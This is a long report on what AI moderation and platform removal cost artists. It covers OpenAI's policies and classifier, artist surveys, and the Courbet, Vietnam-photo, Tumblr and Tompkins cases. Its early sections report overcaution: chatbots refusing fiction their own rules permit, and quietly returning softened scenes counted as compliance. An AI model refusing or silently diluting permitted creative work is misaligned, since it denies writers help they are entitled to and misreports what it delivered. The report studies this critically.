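# Who Bears the Cost When AI Moderation Refuses Artists

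## What a refusal is and how its cost can be counted

Content moderation is deciding what people may publish, see or make through an online service. Companies now leave most of the first decisions to software. Social networks, shops and streaming services remove or hide artists' finished work, and AI chatbots and image generators refuse to help artists make new work. The software is meant to stop real harm, such as threats, sexual images of children and instructions for weapons, but it also stops some novels, songs and paintings that deal with violence or sex.

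A refusal is any decision by an AI tool or platform not to make, show, distribute or sell a work, whether a model, a filter or a person makes that decision. A mistaken refusal blocks work that the provider's own rules allow, while a refusal by rule correctly applies a rule that bars lawful art. Better software can fix mistaken refusals, but only a change of policy can fix refusals by rule.

### One murder scene, six places to stop it

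Suppose a crime novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which a man stabs his brother in a kitchen.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company behind ChatGPT wants its models to behave. Under the version of October 27, 2025, a model should not produce erotica or extreme gore "except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where such material is appropriate. A stabbing in a crime novel has an artistic context, and few such scenes amount to extreme gore anyway. OpenAI also instructs the model never to refuse unless its rules require it, so refusing the kitchen scene would be a mistake.

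Small changes to the request alter that. If the brother dies by poison, the novelist might want the scene to show the killer preparing it, with quantities and temperatures. OpenAI bars detailed, actionable instructions for harming people, whatever the context. A novel that printed them might well be lawful, so this is a refusal by rule. The standard for existing text is looser. OpenAI lets the model rework sensitive material that the user supplies, provided it adds none of its own, so a novelist who pastes in her own bloody draft and asks for better grammar should get that help.

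A filter may check the prompt before the model writes anything. Such filters use a classifier, a program that scores how likely text, images or sound are to break a rule. OpenAI offers developers a free classifier that gives a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories, according to its developers' guide, *Moderation*. A score above a certain threshold is flagged as a violation, which may or may not lead to a refusal. In the guide's example, a single frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, where it scores 0.38. The threshold need not be 0.5. In a forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reports an image flagged for violence at 0.35 and wants to avoid false alarms over pictures that merely contain a weapon or a skull.

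The novelist's problem comes more from the definition than from the arithmetic. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines the category of violence as "content that depicts death, violence, or physical injury", with no exception for fiction. The kitchen scene fits that definition, so a flag would describe it accurately. But the flag wouldn't show that the scene breaks a rule, since OpenAI's rules for its own models permit it. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals and not as an automatic decision to block, but developers can choose whether to follow that advice. A writing app that blocks every flagged passage will refuse crime fiction even if its own terms welcome it. OpenAI also keeps upgrading the classifier and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration, so a chapter that passed in March could fail in June with no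 change to the text or the rule.

The classifier is also better at some subjects than others. OpenAI tested it on text at its release in September 2024, using a measure (the area under the precision-recall curve) that reaches 1 when a classifier finds every violation and flags nothing else. Sexual content scored 0.950, violence 0.875 and graphic violence 0.822. Threatening harassment scored lowest of the thirteen categories, at 0.637, and threats are common in the dialogue of crime novels. It is hard to say how far these figures apply to fiction, because apart from a test set of its own, OpenAI names only collections of tweets, forum posts and comments.

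A model can still refuse a prompt that has passed the filter. Companies use examples and feedback to train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may learn a broader rule than its makers intended. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that people discuss violence in fictional and historical ways, and that the line between benign and harmful uses can be subtle. It has also strengthened ChatGPT's recognition of warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation, where each message looks harmless alone. A novelist who spends three months writing from a murderer's point of view may produce a pattern of that kind. One user of OpenAI's forum titled an angry thread *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, which is a fair definition of a mistaken refusal, though the thread doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

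The model can also give the writer less than they asked for. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. In the approved answer, the model declines the explicit part in half a sentence and then writes a tamer story. OpenAI classes that answer as compliant, so a count of refusals could easily leave it out.

Next, a filter may check the finished text. OpenAI's classifier scores the prompt and output separately, which matters for fiction because a request with no violence in it, such as "the scene where Daniel learns about the will," may produce a scene with plenty. When a tool displays its answer word by word, the scores arrive only after the whole text exists, so a writer could see a murder scene appear on the screen and then disappear.

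A flag can also lead to the novelist losing the account. According to OpenAI, automated systems pick out conversations, which trained staff then read in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user, and a ban may extend to the user's other accounts. Users can appeal. For certain violations, OpenAI sends a warning first and deactivates the account if the user ignores it. Human review ought to favour novelists, because the writing that software flags looks ordinary to a reader, but it may not always do so. In *My ChatGPT account Access has been terminated. I need some help*, a forum user who describes himself as a South Korean novelist and cartoonist blames the loss of his account on an error about material for his novels and screenplays, and reports several appeals. The post gives only his side of the dispute. Companies that store writing can also lock writers out.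 In *Unpersoned*, Doctorow describes how the romance writer K. Renee lost access to her Google Docs account in March 2024 over "inappropriate" content in private files. She never regained access or learned what had triggered the lockout.

Account penalties exist because of missed harm, the harm people suffer when moderation lets harmful material through. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user who, more than seven months later, carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI staff had considered referring the user to the police. In a letter to the Canadian government, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time. The classifier had detected the account, and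 the miss came in the human judgment that followed. The attacker had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible and would periodically review its thresholds for detecting violence. She did not say whether the thresholds would go up or down. If they are lowered, the software will flag more people who write about violence as well as more who plan it.

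Once a book is finished, with or without the chatbot, a publisher, shop or social network can still turn it away, or show posts about it to fewer people without removing them, which is called downranking (users usually call it shadowbanning). Self-published writers have little choice of shop. *Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman, 2024) cites an estimate that Amazon sold over 90% of the world's self-published books as of 2019. These companies can also reject a book because of how it was made rather than what it contains. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) describes how the publisher Hachette withdrew a novel by a writer named Ballard, who denies using AI herself but says that an acquaintance she hired to work on an earlier edition did. Some readers will take the withdrawal as proof that she used AI, even if the publisher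 was only unsure.

### What a refusal takes from someone

A refusal cost is whatever a refusal takes from a person. For the crime novelist it could take any of these forms:

| Cost | What happens | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She rewords the request, tries another tool or writes an appeal | The provider, from its logs, and the writer |
| Income | A shop drops the book, or a ban interrupts paid work | The writer and the shop |
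| Audience | A social network hides her posts about the book | The platform; the writer can only guess |
| Access | A lockout closes the account that holds her drafts | The provider and the writer |
| An idea never tried | She expects a refusal and leaves the stabbing out | Nobody |
| A softened text | The tool returns a scene that cuts away before the knife appears | Nobody, unless someone compares the answer with the request |

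Ideas never tried and softened text are hard to count because neither leaves a record of a refusal. A provider's logs omit the requests that people had given up sending. Softened text looks like a success, and if the tool tones down a scene without notice, the writer may attribute the result to weak prose and never suspect a rule.

Asking people directly can recover part of this. In April 2026 Ellipsus, which makes writing software without AI features, surveyed writers and readers about a related problem, the fear that others will mistake one's work for AI output. Mizrach (2026), in *Our Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading in the Age of AI*, reports 5,202 responses, with nearly half of the respondents sharing that fear. Some had stopped posting their work, and others had simplified their vocabulary, removed dashes or added deliberate errors. They were responding to suspicious readers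 rather than refusals, and people who answer a survey by a maker of AI-free software are hardly a representative sample of writers. But a novelist could plausibly make the same changes after a few refusals, and they would not appear in any log.

### Two writers and one average

Time is the easiest cost of a refusal to count, but the wrong counting method can hide it. In a hypothetical example, two writers each send a chatbot 40 requests a week, all within the provider's rules, and lose ten minutes to every refusal. One writes family sagas and has 2% of requests refused, which averages 0.8 refusals, or 8 minutes, a week. The other writes crime and has 15% refused, which averages six refusals, or an hour, a week. Over a year, the saga writer loses about seven hours and the crime writer loses 52.

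Now let nine users in ten resemble the saga writer. The average refusal rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15% = 3.3%.

A provider could truthfully publish this figure, but no user in the example has a rate close to it. Ten such users lose a total of 132 minutes a week, and the crime writer loses 60 of them.

The average is also a poor guide to what to fix first. Halving the saga writers' rate, from 2% to 1%, lowers the average to 2.4%, while halving the crime writer's rate, from 15% to 7.5%, lowers it only to 2.55%. A provider aiming for the lowest average would therefore save nine people four minutes each before it saved one person half an hour. That is defensible by total time, since it saves 36 minutes rather than 30, but anyone concerned about how unevenly the burden falls would start with the crime writer.

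Refusals can also do harm that goes unrecorded, when users stop asking. Suppose all six of the crime writer's refusals came from ten violent scenes among her forty requests, and she stops asking for such scenes. Her remaining thirty requests all go through, so her refusal rate falls to zero and the average across the ten users falls to about 1.8%. By these figures the tool has improved a great deal, but she now writes the ten scenes without help or leaves them out.

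### Who meets these refusals at all

All of this assumes that artists use AI tools, and many do not. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 35 through convention flyers and artists they trusted. The other 343 came from online communities and had to supply evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio. Nobody was paid to take part. Of those who answered, 85% never use generative AI in their work and 88% never use it for images. Generative AI was disliked by 99%, including 92% who disliked it strongly.

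Those percentages probably overstate the profession's hostility. The researchers advertised a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which they acknowledge tends to attract people with strong and negative views. Most respondents lived in the United States, Canada or Europe, and about two thirds identified as LGBTQ+. Even after a generous correction, abstainers would make up a large part of the field.

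Jiang and colleagues call artists' choice not to use AI "refusal", a usual term in research on why people reject a technology. Their respondents dropped Adobe's software, switched off new features in Photoshop or sought out clients who wanted no AI. This report calls that choice "abstention" to distinguish it from a tool's refusal of an artist's request, because the two differ in who decides and who bears the cost. Roughly a third of respondents said bosses or clients had encouraged them to use AI, and one animator described the encouragement as strong enough to feel mandatory. Artists under such pressure may have their requests refused by a tool they never wanted to use.

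The earlier survey by Lamb and colleagues covered 137 fiction writers in May 2024. The researchers recruited through writers' chat groups and the social media account of the first author, a fiction writer, and paid each participant 20 Canadian dollars. They counted anyone who had ever earned money from a piece of prose fiction as professional. Because the first author is openly queer and disabled and friends passed the invitation to one another, 63% of the sample identified as LGBTQ+ and 62% as disabled or neurodivergent. The researchers took advantage of this and began with the 54 writers who were both. Only three of the 54 had ever used generative AI for writing or related tasks. The paper does not report this figure for the 75 writers in the comparison group, so readers cannot use it to estimate how many fiction writers in general have used generative AI.

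Surveys of other kinds of writers found far more use of AI. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* covers published novelists, nine in ten of them with traditional publishers. Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025) covers a wider range of writers, including a group of fiction authors. *How Authors Are Thinking About AI*, from the book-promotion company BookBub, covers mostly self-published authors.

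| Survey | Respondents | Period | Use of generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues | 54 queer and disabled fiction writers | May 2024 | 3 of 54 had ever used it |
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 professional visual artists | October 2025 to January 2026 | 85% never use it at work |
| University of Cambridge | 258 published UK novelists | February to May 2025 | 33% |
| Publishers Weekly | 291 fiction authors | Summer 2025 | 42% at least sometimes |
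| BookBub | 1,229 authors, mostly self-published | 2025 | 45% |

The questions differed, so the rows are not directly comparable. How people use the tools matters as much as whether they use them. The British novelists used AI mostly to look up information, and only about 8% used it to edit their text, so few of them would have asked for a murder scene. BookBub's authors also used AI mainly for research, but outlining and plotting were among their other main uses. Of all BookBub respondents, 59% write romance and 35% write mysteries, thrillers or crime, genres in which sex and violence are common. Amateurs should be counted too. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found some form of fiction generation, including fan fiction, roleplay and erotica, in more than a third of the chatbot conversations it examined.

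Complaints about AI refusals therefore come from the artists who use the tools, and those who complain most loudly may not be the largest group. We can't judge how well the filters work from the silence of the 85% of visual artists who abstain. Some users also have reason to keep quiet. In BookBub's survey, 74% of the AI users do not tell their readers that they use it, and an author who hides her use of AI is unlikely to complain publicly about a refusal.

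Removals and closures by platforms and publishers also affect artists who don't use AI. A painter who detests image generators still has to show and sell her work somewhere, and moderation there applies to it whatever tools she used. AI can also cause a refusal indirectly. Lamb and colleagues recount how *Clarkesworld*, a well-paying science fiction magazine, temporarily closed to all submissions in early 2023 after receiving a flood of machine-written stories. Most of these came from a handful of countries in the Global South, and blocking those countries would have shut out the human writers who live there.

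## Art under the nudity rules of social platforms, 2011 to 2019

Social platforms were removing art for nudity long before chatbots began refusing to write murder scenes. Between 2011 and 2019, Facebook added a published list of exceptions to its general ban on nudity, while the blogging site Tumblr went from allowing almost all nudity to banning most of it.

### A Courbet on a teacher's page

Frédéric Durand-Baïssas, a Paris schoolteacher, had about 800 Facebook followers for his posts about art, according to Artnet News. On February 27, 2011, he posted an image of Gustave Courbet's *L'Origine du monde* (1866), a close-up of a naked woman's crotch and torso that hangs in the Musée d'Orsay. Facebook closed his account a few hours later, according to *L'Origine du monde et le devenir de l'art sur un réseau social*, a summary of the case by the law firm CMS. Bouderbala and Schmid's *Facebook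 denies 'censoring' 19th-century vagina painting* reports that he had linked to an article on the painting's history and that the picture appeared as its thumbnail, so the image may have been very small.

Durand's lawyer acknowledged that Facebook banned nude content at the time. Facebook never gave a reason for closing the account, but if the painting was the reason, this was a refusal by rule. Durand sued in October 2011, and the two sides argued for more than four years over which country's courts should hear the case. Facebook's terms sent all disputes to California. In *Clause abusive (Facebook)* (2016), the Cour d'appel de Paris held that this clause was unfair to consumers, because suing in California would cost far more than a personal account was worth, while Facebook could easily defend itself in France.

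When the case itself came to court in February 2018, Facebook's lawyers denied that the painting had caused the closure. They pointed out that Durand had posted it again on a second account, which was still open. They offered no explanation beyond "a simple contractual dispute", and said they could not restore the first account because Facebook keeps the data of deleted accounts for only 90 days.

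Stapley-Brown (2018), in *French court makes mixed ruling in Courbet 'censorship' case*, reports that on March 15, 2018 the court faulted Facebook for closing the account without reasonable notice or reasons. But it found no proof that the Courbet was the cause, and it refused Durand the €20,000 he wanted because he had opened a new account the same day and could not show that he had lost his contacts. The court did not decide whether a social network may remove a work of art. Durand planned to appeal, but the parties settled in August 2019. Harris (2019), in *Long-running Facebook battle over censored Courbet painting gets happy ending*, reports that Facebook agreed to give an undisclosed sum to Le Mur, a street art association. The article's subheading states as fact that Facebook closed the account over the painting, which the timing makes likely but Durand never proved.

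By then the rule had changed. The reporters Bouderbala and Schmid date the change to 2015, when Facebook made clear that it accepted nudity in artworks. Hannah Tager's 2019 article for the Center for Art Law dates it to 2018 and credits the Courbet case. The earlier date is more likely, because Bouderbala and Schmid described the exception before the court ruled. When Facebook published its internal guidelines in April 2018, it also said they reflected standards long in place.

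### A war photograph and a rule applied as written

In 2016 the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted Nick Ut's 1972 photograph of Kim Phuc, a nine-year-old Vietnamese girl running naked down a road after a napalm attack. Facebook removed it under its rule against pictures of naked children and banned Egeland when he criticised the removal, according to DW's *Facebook's Zuckerberg blasted for censorship* (2016). Ingram (2016), in *Facebook Agrees to Reinstate Vietnam Photo After Censorship Backlash*, adds that Facebook also removed a link to a news story in which Kim Phuc said the company was wrong to take her picture down.

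The newspaper *Aftenposten* posted the photograph in protest, and Facebook removed that post too. The newspaper's editor, Espen Egil Hansen, complained in an open letter that Facebook's rules did not distinguish between "child pornography and famous war photographs", as Fortune (2016) reported. Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, then posted the picture, and Facebook removed her post as well. Facebook at first defended the removals, saying it could hardly allow a photograph of a naked child in one instance and not in others. A day later, on September 9, it reversed its decision. It said that such a picture might count as child pornography in some countries, but that this one's historical importance outweighed the case for removing it.

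The removal was what this report calls a refusal by rule, although Justin Osofsky, who ran Facebook's community operations, called it a "mistake". *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies* (Toh, 2016) carries a Reuters investigation in which two former employees said that trainers had shown moderators this photograph as an example of what to remove, because it depicted a naked child, in distress, photographed without her consent. The front-line moderator who first took it down was following that training, and bad software doesn't explain the decision. Senior executives, at least five of whom regularly settled disputes of this kind, intervened and reversed it.

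The next month, Kaplan and Osofsky (2016), in *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards*, promised to allow more items that people found newsworthy or significant "even if they might otherwise violate our standards". This helps a Pulitzer-winning photograph more than the work of an unknown photographer, whose significance nobody has yet established. An unknown photographer also couldn't appeal the removal of a single post, because in 2016 Facebook took appeals only over whole profiles and pages. In April 2018, Bickert (2018), in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, announced that users could appeal when Facebook removed a post for nudity, and that a person would always review the appeal, typically within 24 hours.

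### Tumblr bans adult content

Tumblr had been unusually open to sexual material, and many queer artists had built an audience there. In early December 2018, its chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, announced that the site would ban adult content from December 17. Tumblr's help pages, as quoted by GCN, defined this as including "photos, videos, or GIFs that show real-life human genitals or female-presenting nipples". The ban also covered any depiction of a sex act, including drawings. Tumblr made exceptions for breastfeeding, birth, health, political or newsworthy nudity, and written erotica. Fortune (2018) reported that nude sculptures and illustrations were also allowed. An illustrator could therefore post a drawing of two naked people who weren't having sex, but a photographer could post a nude photograph of the same two people only if an exception applied.

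Tumblr relied on a classifier to find the banned images, with human moderators to train and correct it. D'Onofrio warned that telling adult content from a nude protest or Michelangelo's *David* "is not simple at scale" and that there would be mistakes, which began immediately. Sarah Burstein, a law professor, ran a Tumblr blog about design patents, which consist almost entirely of black-and-white line drawings. According to EFF's *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*, the system flagged her posts of a boot scrubber, troll socks, a tyre and an inflatable flamingo, among many others. It also flagged Tumblr's own examples of acceptable images. When CNN (2019) tested the system with its own posts, a picture of bare-breasted French protesters in silver paint got through, but pictures of a crowd of mannequins and of topless women with "my body is not obscene" painted on their skin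 in Spanish did not.

Nobody outside the company knew what settings produced these results. A very low threshold for flagging images would explain some of them, because it catches more nudes but also wrongly flags more harmless images, such as pictures of socks. A higher threshold would have restored Burstein's drawings, but not the nude photographs that the rule banned.

D'Onofrio justified the ban by saying that more people would feel comfortable on a site without adult content, and that plenty of other sites offered it. He also said the new policy should not be confused with Tumblr's existing ban on child abuse images. Outsiders connected the two anyway. According to The Conversation, Apple had removed Tumblr's app from its store the month before, after such images were found on the site. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, named another likely cause, SESTA/FOSTA,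 a 2018 US law that made platforms liable for some user content connected with prostitution. Pluralistic (2022), Doctorow's blog, calls Apple's pressure an open secret. Tumblr never confirmed either explanation.

Tumblr's traffic fell after the ban. The Independent's *Tumblr Porn Ban* reported that a fifth of users had left, but its figures are for visits, not users, and show a 16% drop, from 521 million in December to 437 million in January. Automattic, the owner of WordPress, bought the site in 2019 and replaced the classifier. New York City's human rights commission had meanwhile begun investigating whether the ban disproportionately affected LGBTQ users. Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement* reports that in 2022 Tumblr agreed to have an expert examine its algorithms for bias and to re-examine about 3,000 successful appeals. The commission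 made no formal legal complaint, so the settlement doesn't establish that the bias existed. Tumblr allowed nudity again in November 2022, though Automattic's chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, had explained that the old permissive policy could not return.

### Betty Tompkins loses her account

Betty Tompkins is an American painter known for large photorealistic close-ups of sex. *Betty Tompkins Ousted from Instagram for Posting Classic Painting of Penetration* (Selvin, 2019) reports that early on April 26, 2019, she posted a picture of *Fuck Painting #1* (1969) from an exhibition catalogue on Instagram. The painting belongs to the Centre Pompidou in Paris. Instagram, which Facebook had owned since 2012, removed the post later that day. Tompkins then posted a photograph of the catalogue's written description of the work, and the next day she found her account deactivated, according to Elephant's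 *Turner Prize Shortlist, and Betty Tompkins Ousted From Instagram*. The Art Newspaper reported that she had lost about a dozen images over the previous five years but had never lost her account.

Instagram restored it several days later, after a formal report from Tompkins and many complaints from her followers. It gave no explanation, which makes the case hard to classify. Instagram's rules at the time barred photos showing genitals or intercourse and added that "nudity in photos of paintings and sculptures is OK, too". Tompkins's painting shows penetration as well as nudity, and the exception didn't mention sex, so a moderator could have read the rules as either allowing or barring it. By December 2023, according to Don't Delete Art's *Tips for Posting Art*, the rules of Meta (formerly Facebook) expressly allowed sexual activity in non-photographic art, though only adults could see it.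 Under those rules, removing the painting would be a mistake.

About six months after the deactivation, Instagram invited Tompkins and other art world figures to a private discussion. Attendees had to sign non-disclosure agreements, Eckardt reported in *Accused of Censorship, Instagram Turns to Artists Like Betty Tompkins*.

### Paint allowed, photographs barred

By 2019 the three platforms had arrived at similar rules:

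| Image | Facebook and Instagram, 2019 | Tumblr, from December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Nude painting or sculpture | Allowed | Allowed |
| Photograph showing an adult's genitals | Barred, with few exceptions | Barred, with few exceptions |
| Photograph showing a woman's nipple | Mostly barred; breastfeeding and mastectomy scars allowed, and protest on Facebook | Mostly barred; breastfeeding, birth, health and political speech allowed |
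| Photograph showing a man's nipple | Allowed | Allowed |
| Painting or drawing of a sex act | Unclear | Barred |

Facebook's exception covered photographs of "paintings, sculptures, and other art that depicts nude figures". It did not define "other art", so photographers could not tell whether their work counted, as the artist Emma Shapiro complains in 1854 Photography's *How artists are fighting Instagram's nipple censorship*. Instagram's guidelines recognised that some users had artistic reasons for posting nudes, but still barred them.

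The rules therefore restrict photographers of the nude by design. They also restrict performance artists who work naked, because their online audience can see the work only in photographs or video. Women face a further restriction, since a man can post a bare-chested self-portrait but a woman making the same picture has to cover her nipples or qualify for an exception. The exceptions reflect a narrow idea of what a woman's body is for. According to a critique in The Conversation, Tumblr's rules limited female nudity to reproduction and health.

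The nipple rule is especially awkward for trans and non-binary artists, because a moderator has to look at a chest and decide whether it is female. Tumblr's phrase "female-presenting" bases that decision on appearance. Its health exception covered gender confirmation surgery, so a trans man documenting his operation had some protection. A trans woman posing topless would escape the ban only if the moderator did not see her as a woman. An artist partway through a transition could hardly predict the moderator's decision.

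Painters, by contrast, should lose work only by error, and realists are most at risk from a classifier that cannot tell paint from skin. Kit King, a Canadian painter of hyper-realistic figures, told the Center for Art Law that she had never broken the guidelines, yet Facebook and Instagram removed her paintings even after she covered parts of them with black bars. Hilde Atalanta, who runs an educational project called The Vulva Gallery, asks people for photographs and repaints them because Instagram allows the paintings but not the photographs. Instagram still deleted the account for 24 hours in 2018, according to EFF's *Explicitly Art or Sexually Explicit?*.

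### Why the platforms drew the line there

Reuters reported that Facebook received more than a million complaints a day in 2016. By April 2018, the company had more than 7,500 content reviewers. If the complaints were divided evenly, each reviewer would handle about 133 a day, with 3.6 minutes for each in an eight-hour shift without breaks. This overestimates the time they had, since reviewers take days off and also check what the software finds. Even if they were right 99% of the time, they would make 10,000 mistakes a day. A rule for people working at that speed has to depend on something they can see quickly, such as whether a picture is a painting. They can't judge in three minutes whether a nude photograph has artistic merit, and many artists would not want them to make that judgment.

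Users' expectations also matter. Facebook said it restricted nudity because some people "may be sensitive to this type of content", and it allowed users as young as 13. Kaplan and Osofsky pointed out that an image acceptable in one country may be offensive or illegal in another.

US law gives platforms strong reason to remove sexual images of children and much less reason to remove adult nudes. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if, among other things, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value when taken as a whole. A painting in the Pompidou's collection is unlikely to qualify. Another US law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. But in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) the court allowed states to ban sexual images of children without proving them obscene, and a later federal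 statute extends even to some drawings and paintings. A platform that mistakes a child for an adult risks spreading evidence of a crime. The law does not require platforms to take that risk for the sake of art, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

Consent is the harder problem because nothing in a nude photograph shows whether the person in it agreed to be photographed or to have the picture put online. Facebook said it removed sexual images by default "to prevent the sharing of non-consensual or underage content". If it waited for proof of harm, a woman whose former partner had posted her picture would have to find it and argue for its removal while other people copied it. She would bear the harm, and she might not even have an account. For nude photographs, a cautious rule seems right even though it also removes pictures of willing models.

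Consent doesn't fully explain the rule. A painter can copy a photograph, and viewers can't tell from the finished canvas whether the sitter agreed. Mia Boulukos, for example, paints from nude selfies that friends and strangers send her. Consent also doesn't explain why a man's chest is acceptable, since he might not have agreed to the picture either. The platforms could reply, probably correctly, that a leaked topless photograph usually does a woman more damage than a man. Shapiro argues that the damage comes partly from treating women's nipples as indecent, and that people would mind less if they saw them more often. She cites the breastfeeding mothers who protested at Facebook's headquarters in 2008. Facebook gradually allowed more of their pictures up to 2014, while public support for breastfeeding was growing, but the timing doesn't show which change caused the other.

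### Whether the disputes fixed the problem

Facebook's written rules improved. In 2011 it banned nude content, but it later allowed nudity in art, made exceptions for newsworthy images that broke its rules, and accepted appeals over single posts. Monika Bickert, who led its global policy, said the war photograph had shown the need for exceptions, according to KQED.

Facebook kept removing artworks after its rules allowed them. In 2017, about two years after it had accepted nudity in artworks, it removed a photograph of the Venus of Willendorf, a limestone figurine some 30,000 years old. DW's *Artworks that have been banned by Facebook* recounts that it also deleted a post of Delacroix's *Liberty Leading the People* and later apologised. These mistakes were unusually easy to avoid, since almost anyone who has opened an art history book would recognise the Delacroix. Bickert attributed most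 errors to fallible people rather than unclear policies, which suggests that adding more exceptions would not have prevented them. Even with the art exception, users could report an artwork and reviewers could remove it as "sexually suggestive", according to Apollo's *Why Facebook's art censorship has landed it in court*.

How quickly people got their work back seems to have depended on who noticed. Facebook defended removing the Norwegian posts, then reversed itself a day later, after a prime minister and a national newspaper complained. Atalanta waited 24 hours and received an apology and a verification badge. Tompkins, who had only 15,000 followers but also a painting in a major museum and coverage in the art press, waited several days. Durand, who had 800 followers, never recovered his first account. Four cases can't prove a pattern, especially since reporters are more likely to hear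 of famous people's removals, and Durand lost his account seven years before Facebook offered appeals over individual posts. The cases do fit Shapiro's complaint that Meta acknowledged its mistakes mainly when the rich and famous embarrassed it. She is hardly neutral, since she edits for Don't Delete Art, which campaigns against such removals. She argued in *Three years after censorship meeting, Meta is still not listening to artists* (2022) that the 2019 meeting had changed nothing.

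Artists with large followings still had posts removed. The erotic artist Alphachanneling had more than 819,000 Instagram followers in 2019 and lost posts every month or so. Facebook and Instagram once removed every post advertising a solo exhibition by King, who had 347,000 followers, and temporarily banned her during the show. She said that nobody came, and that she lost eight months' work and the thousands of dollars she had spent shipping the paintings abroad.

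## What removal cost artists on Instagram and TikTok, 2019 to 2026

King's account of her empty exhibition describes what one artist lost because of a removal. Researchers have since collected similar accounts from larger groups, though mostly from people who came forward because they had lost something.

### A survey of people who lost posts or accounts

*The emotional and financial impact of de-platforming on creators at the margins* (Are and Briggs, 2023) surveyed 123 people who had lost posts or accounts on Instagram or TikTok after posting nudity or material related to sex work. Carolina Are, a researcher who also teaches pole dancing, had herself had accounts deleted by both platforms. She shared the questionnaire with her 350,000-plus followers, and XBIZ, a news site for the adult industry, publicised it. Respondents had to be adults, and they had to have received negative comments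 as well. Are included the second condition because she had noticed that waves of hostile comments often came before a removal.

The open-ended questions covered what the platform had removed, why respondents thought it had done so, how they had tried to recover it and how the loss had affected them. Only 41 people, a third of the sample, answered in full, and the detailed findings are based on their answers.

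Some of the 41 respondents described very large losses. One had made more than 8,000 a month on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for sexual content, but after losing an account with a big following felt lucky to make more than 3,000. This person had opened a new account but was often too scared to advertise on it, which accounts for part of the drop. A photographer's income fell from several thousand dollars a month to almost nothing. The photographer, who also blamed the pandemic, had taken on more sex work for less pay. Another respondent lost touch with people who had already commissioned work.

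The psychological effects were just as serious. Respondents wrote of shame, isolation and grief. One became so depressed that they barely painted any more. They took several other jobs and called themselves "a failed artist". Another had permanently stopped making art full time.

These answers are good evidence that a removal can wreck an artist's income, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. People whose posts were restored within hours had little reason to fill in a long questionnaire. People who had left social media altogether probably never saw it, and Instagram put off others by flagging the survey link as dangerous. Are and Briggs argue that their sample is realistic because platforms remove sex workers' accounts especially often. That argument supports the mix of occupations in the sample, but not the size of the reported losses. Without a comparison group, it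 is also hard to separate the effect of a removal from that of the pandemic.

### From a removed post to a lost career

Artists lose viewers first. When Instagram deletes an account, the artist loses the list of followers along with the pictures. Savannah Spirit, a photographer and founding curator of Don't Delete Art, has lost several accounts. In PEN America's *On World Day Against Cyber Censorship, Coalition Launches New Anti-Censorship Resource*, she describes being locked out "with no access to your data and network." She can open a new account, but her old followers will not know about it unless they look for it.

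Sales fall next, because buyers and clients were among those followers. The artist's own website may not replace the lost sales. The payment processor Stripe closed the photographer Jordanna Kalman's account for "pornography" while her nudes were on her site, according to 1854 Photography. Some clients also require a minimum number of followers. A pole dancer in the survey by Are and Briggs said some jobs in Los Angeles went only to people with more than 5,000 or 6,000 followers.

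Losing touch with galleries does slower damage. The Grapa's *6 Things Every Artist Should Know About Instagram´s Censorship of Art* cites a 2023 industry report in which galleries named Instagram as one of their main ways of finding new artists, just behind personal recommendations. *Censored* (Shapiro, 2022) reports that Robert Andy Coombs, a photographer who describes himself as gay and disabled, lost his main account after he shared a photograph of his work from a show at a New York gallery. Coombs told The Art Newspaper that galleries can't promote his pictures when they include him in a group show. While he was studying photography at Yale, established artists who liked his work could not share it as they shared other students'. The painter Tiffany Cole suspects that galleries take this into account when they choose whom to work with. She may well be right, but a gallery that passes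 over an artist for this reason is unlikely to say so, and the artist may never know it had considered her.

Artists also change their work to avoid removal. The Art Newspaper (2020) reported that Instagram blocked Dirk Dzimirsky even though he covers the nipples in his pictures. He said that he could no longer post even a link to art without nudity if there was a nude elsewhere on the same website, and that he was "not posting much these days". Another artist, who posts as c.v.brumund, responded to losing her account by covering the breasts and genitals of her nudes with fruit, which led to a new series. Don't Delete Art, which campaigns against removals, includes advice on pixelating images in its guide for artists.

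Two smaller studies reached similar conclusions. *Exposed or Erased* (Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver, 2024) interviewed 14 visual artists whose work platforms had removed or hidden, and found professional, emotional, financial and artistic consequences. *Beyond Initial Removal* (Register, Grasso and colleagues, 2024) worked with five people whom Instagram had blocked, banned or deleted, and wrote their stories with them. The work lasted more than a year, long enough to see whether people recover, and the study found lasting damage to their livelihoods and mental health. The five were advocates and educators in fields such as anti-racism and LGBTQ+ sex education, so their experience is relevant to artists only by analogy.

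### Posts that stay up but nobody sees

An artist can see when a post has been deleted. A downranked post stays up, and all she sees is a low number of views, which could also come from a dull picture or a change in how Instagram ranks everyone's posts.

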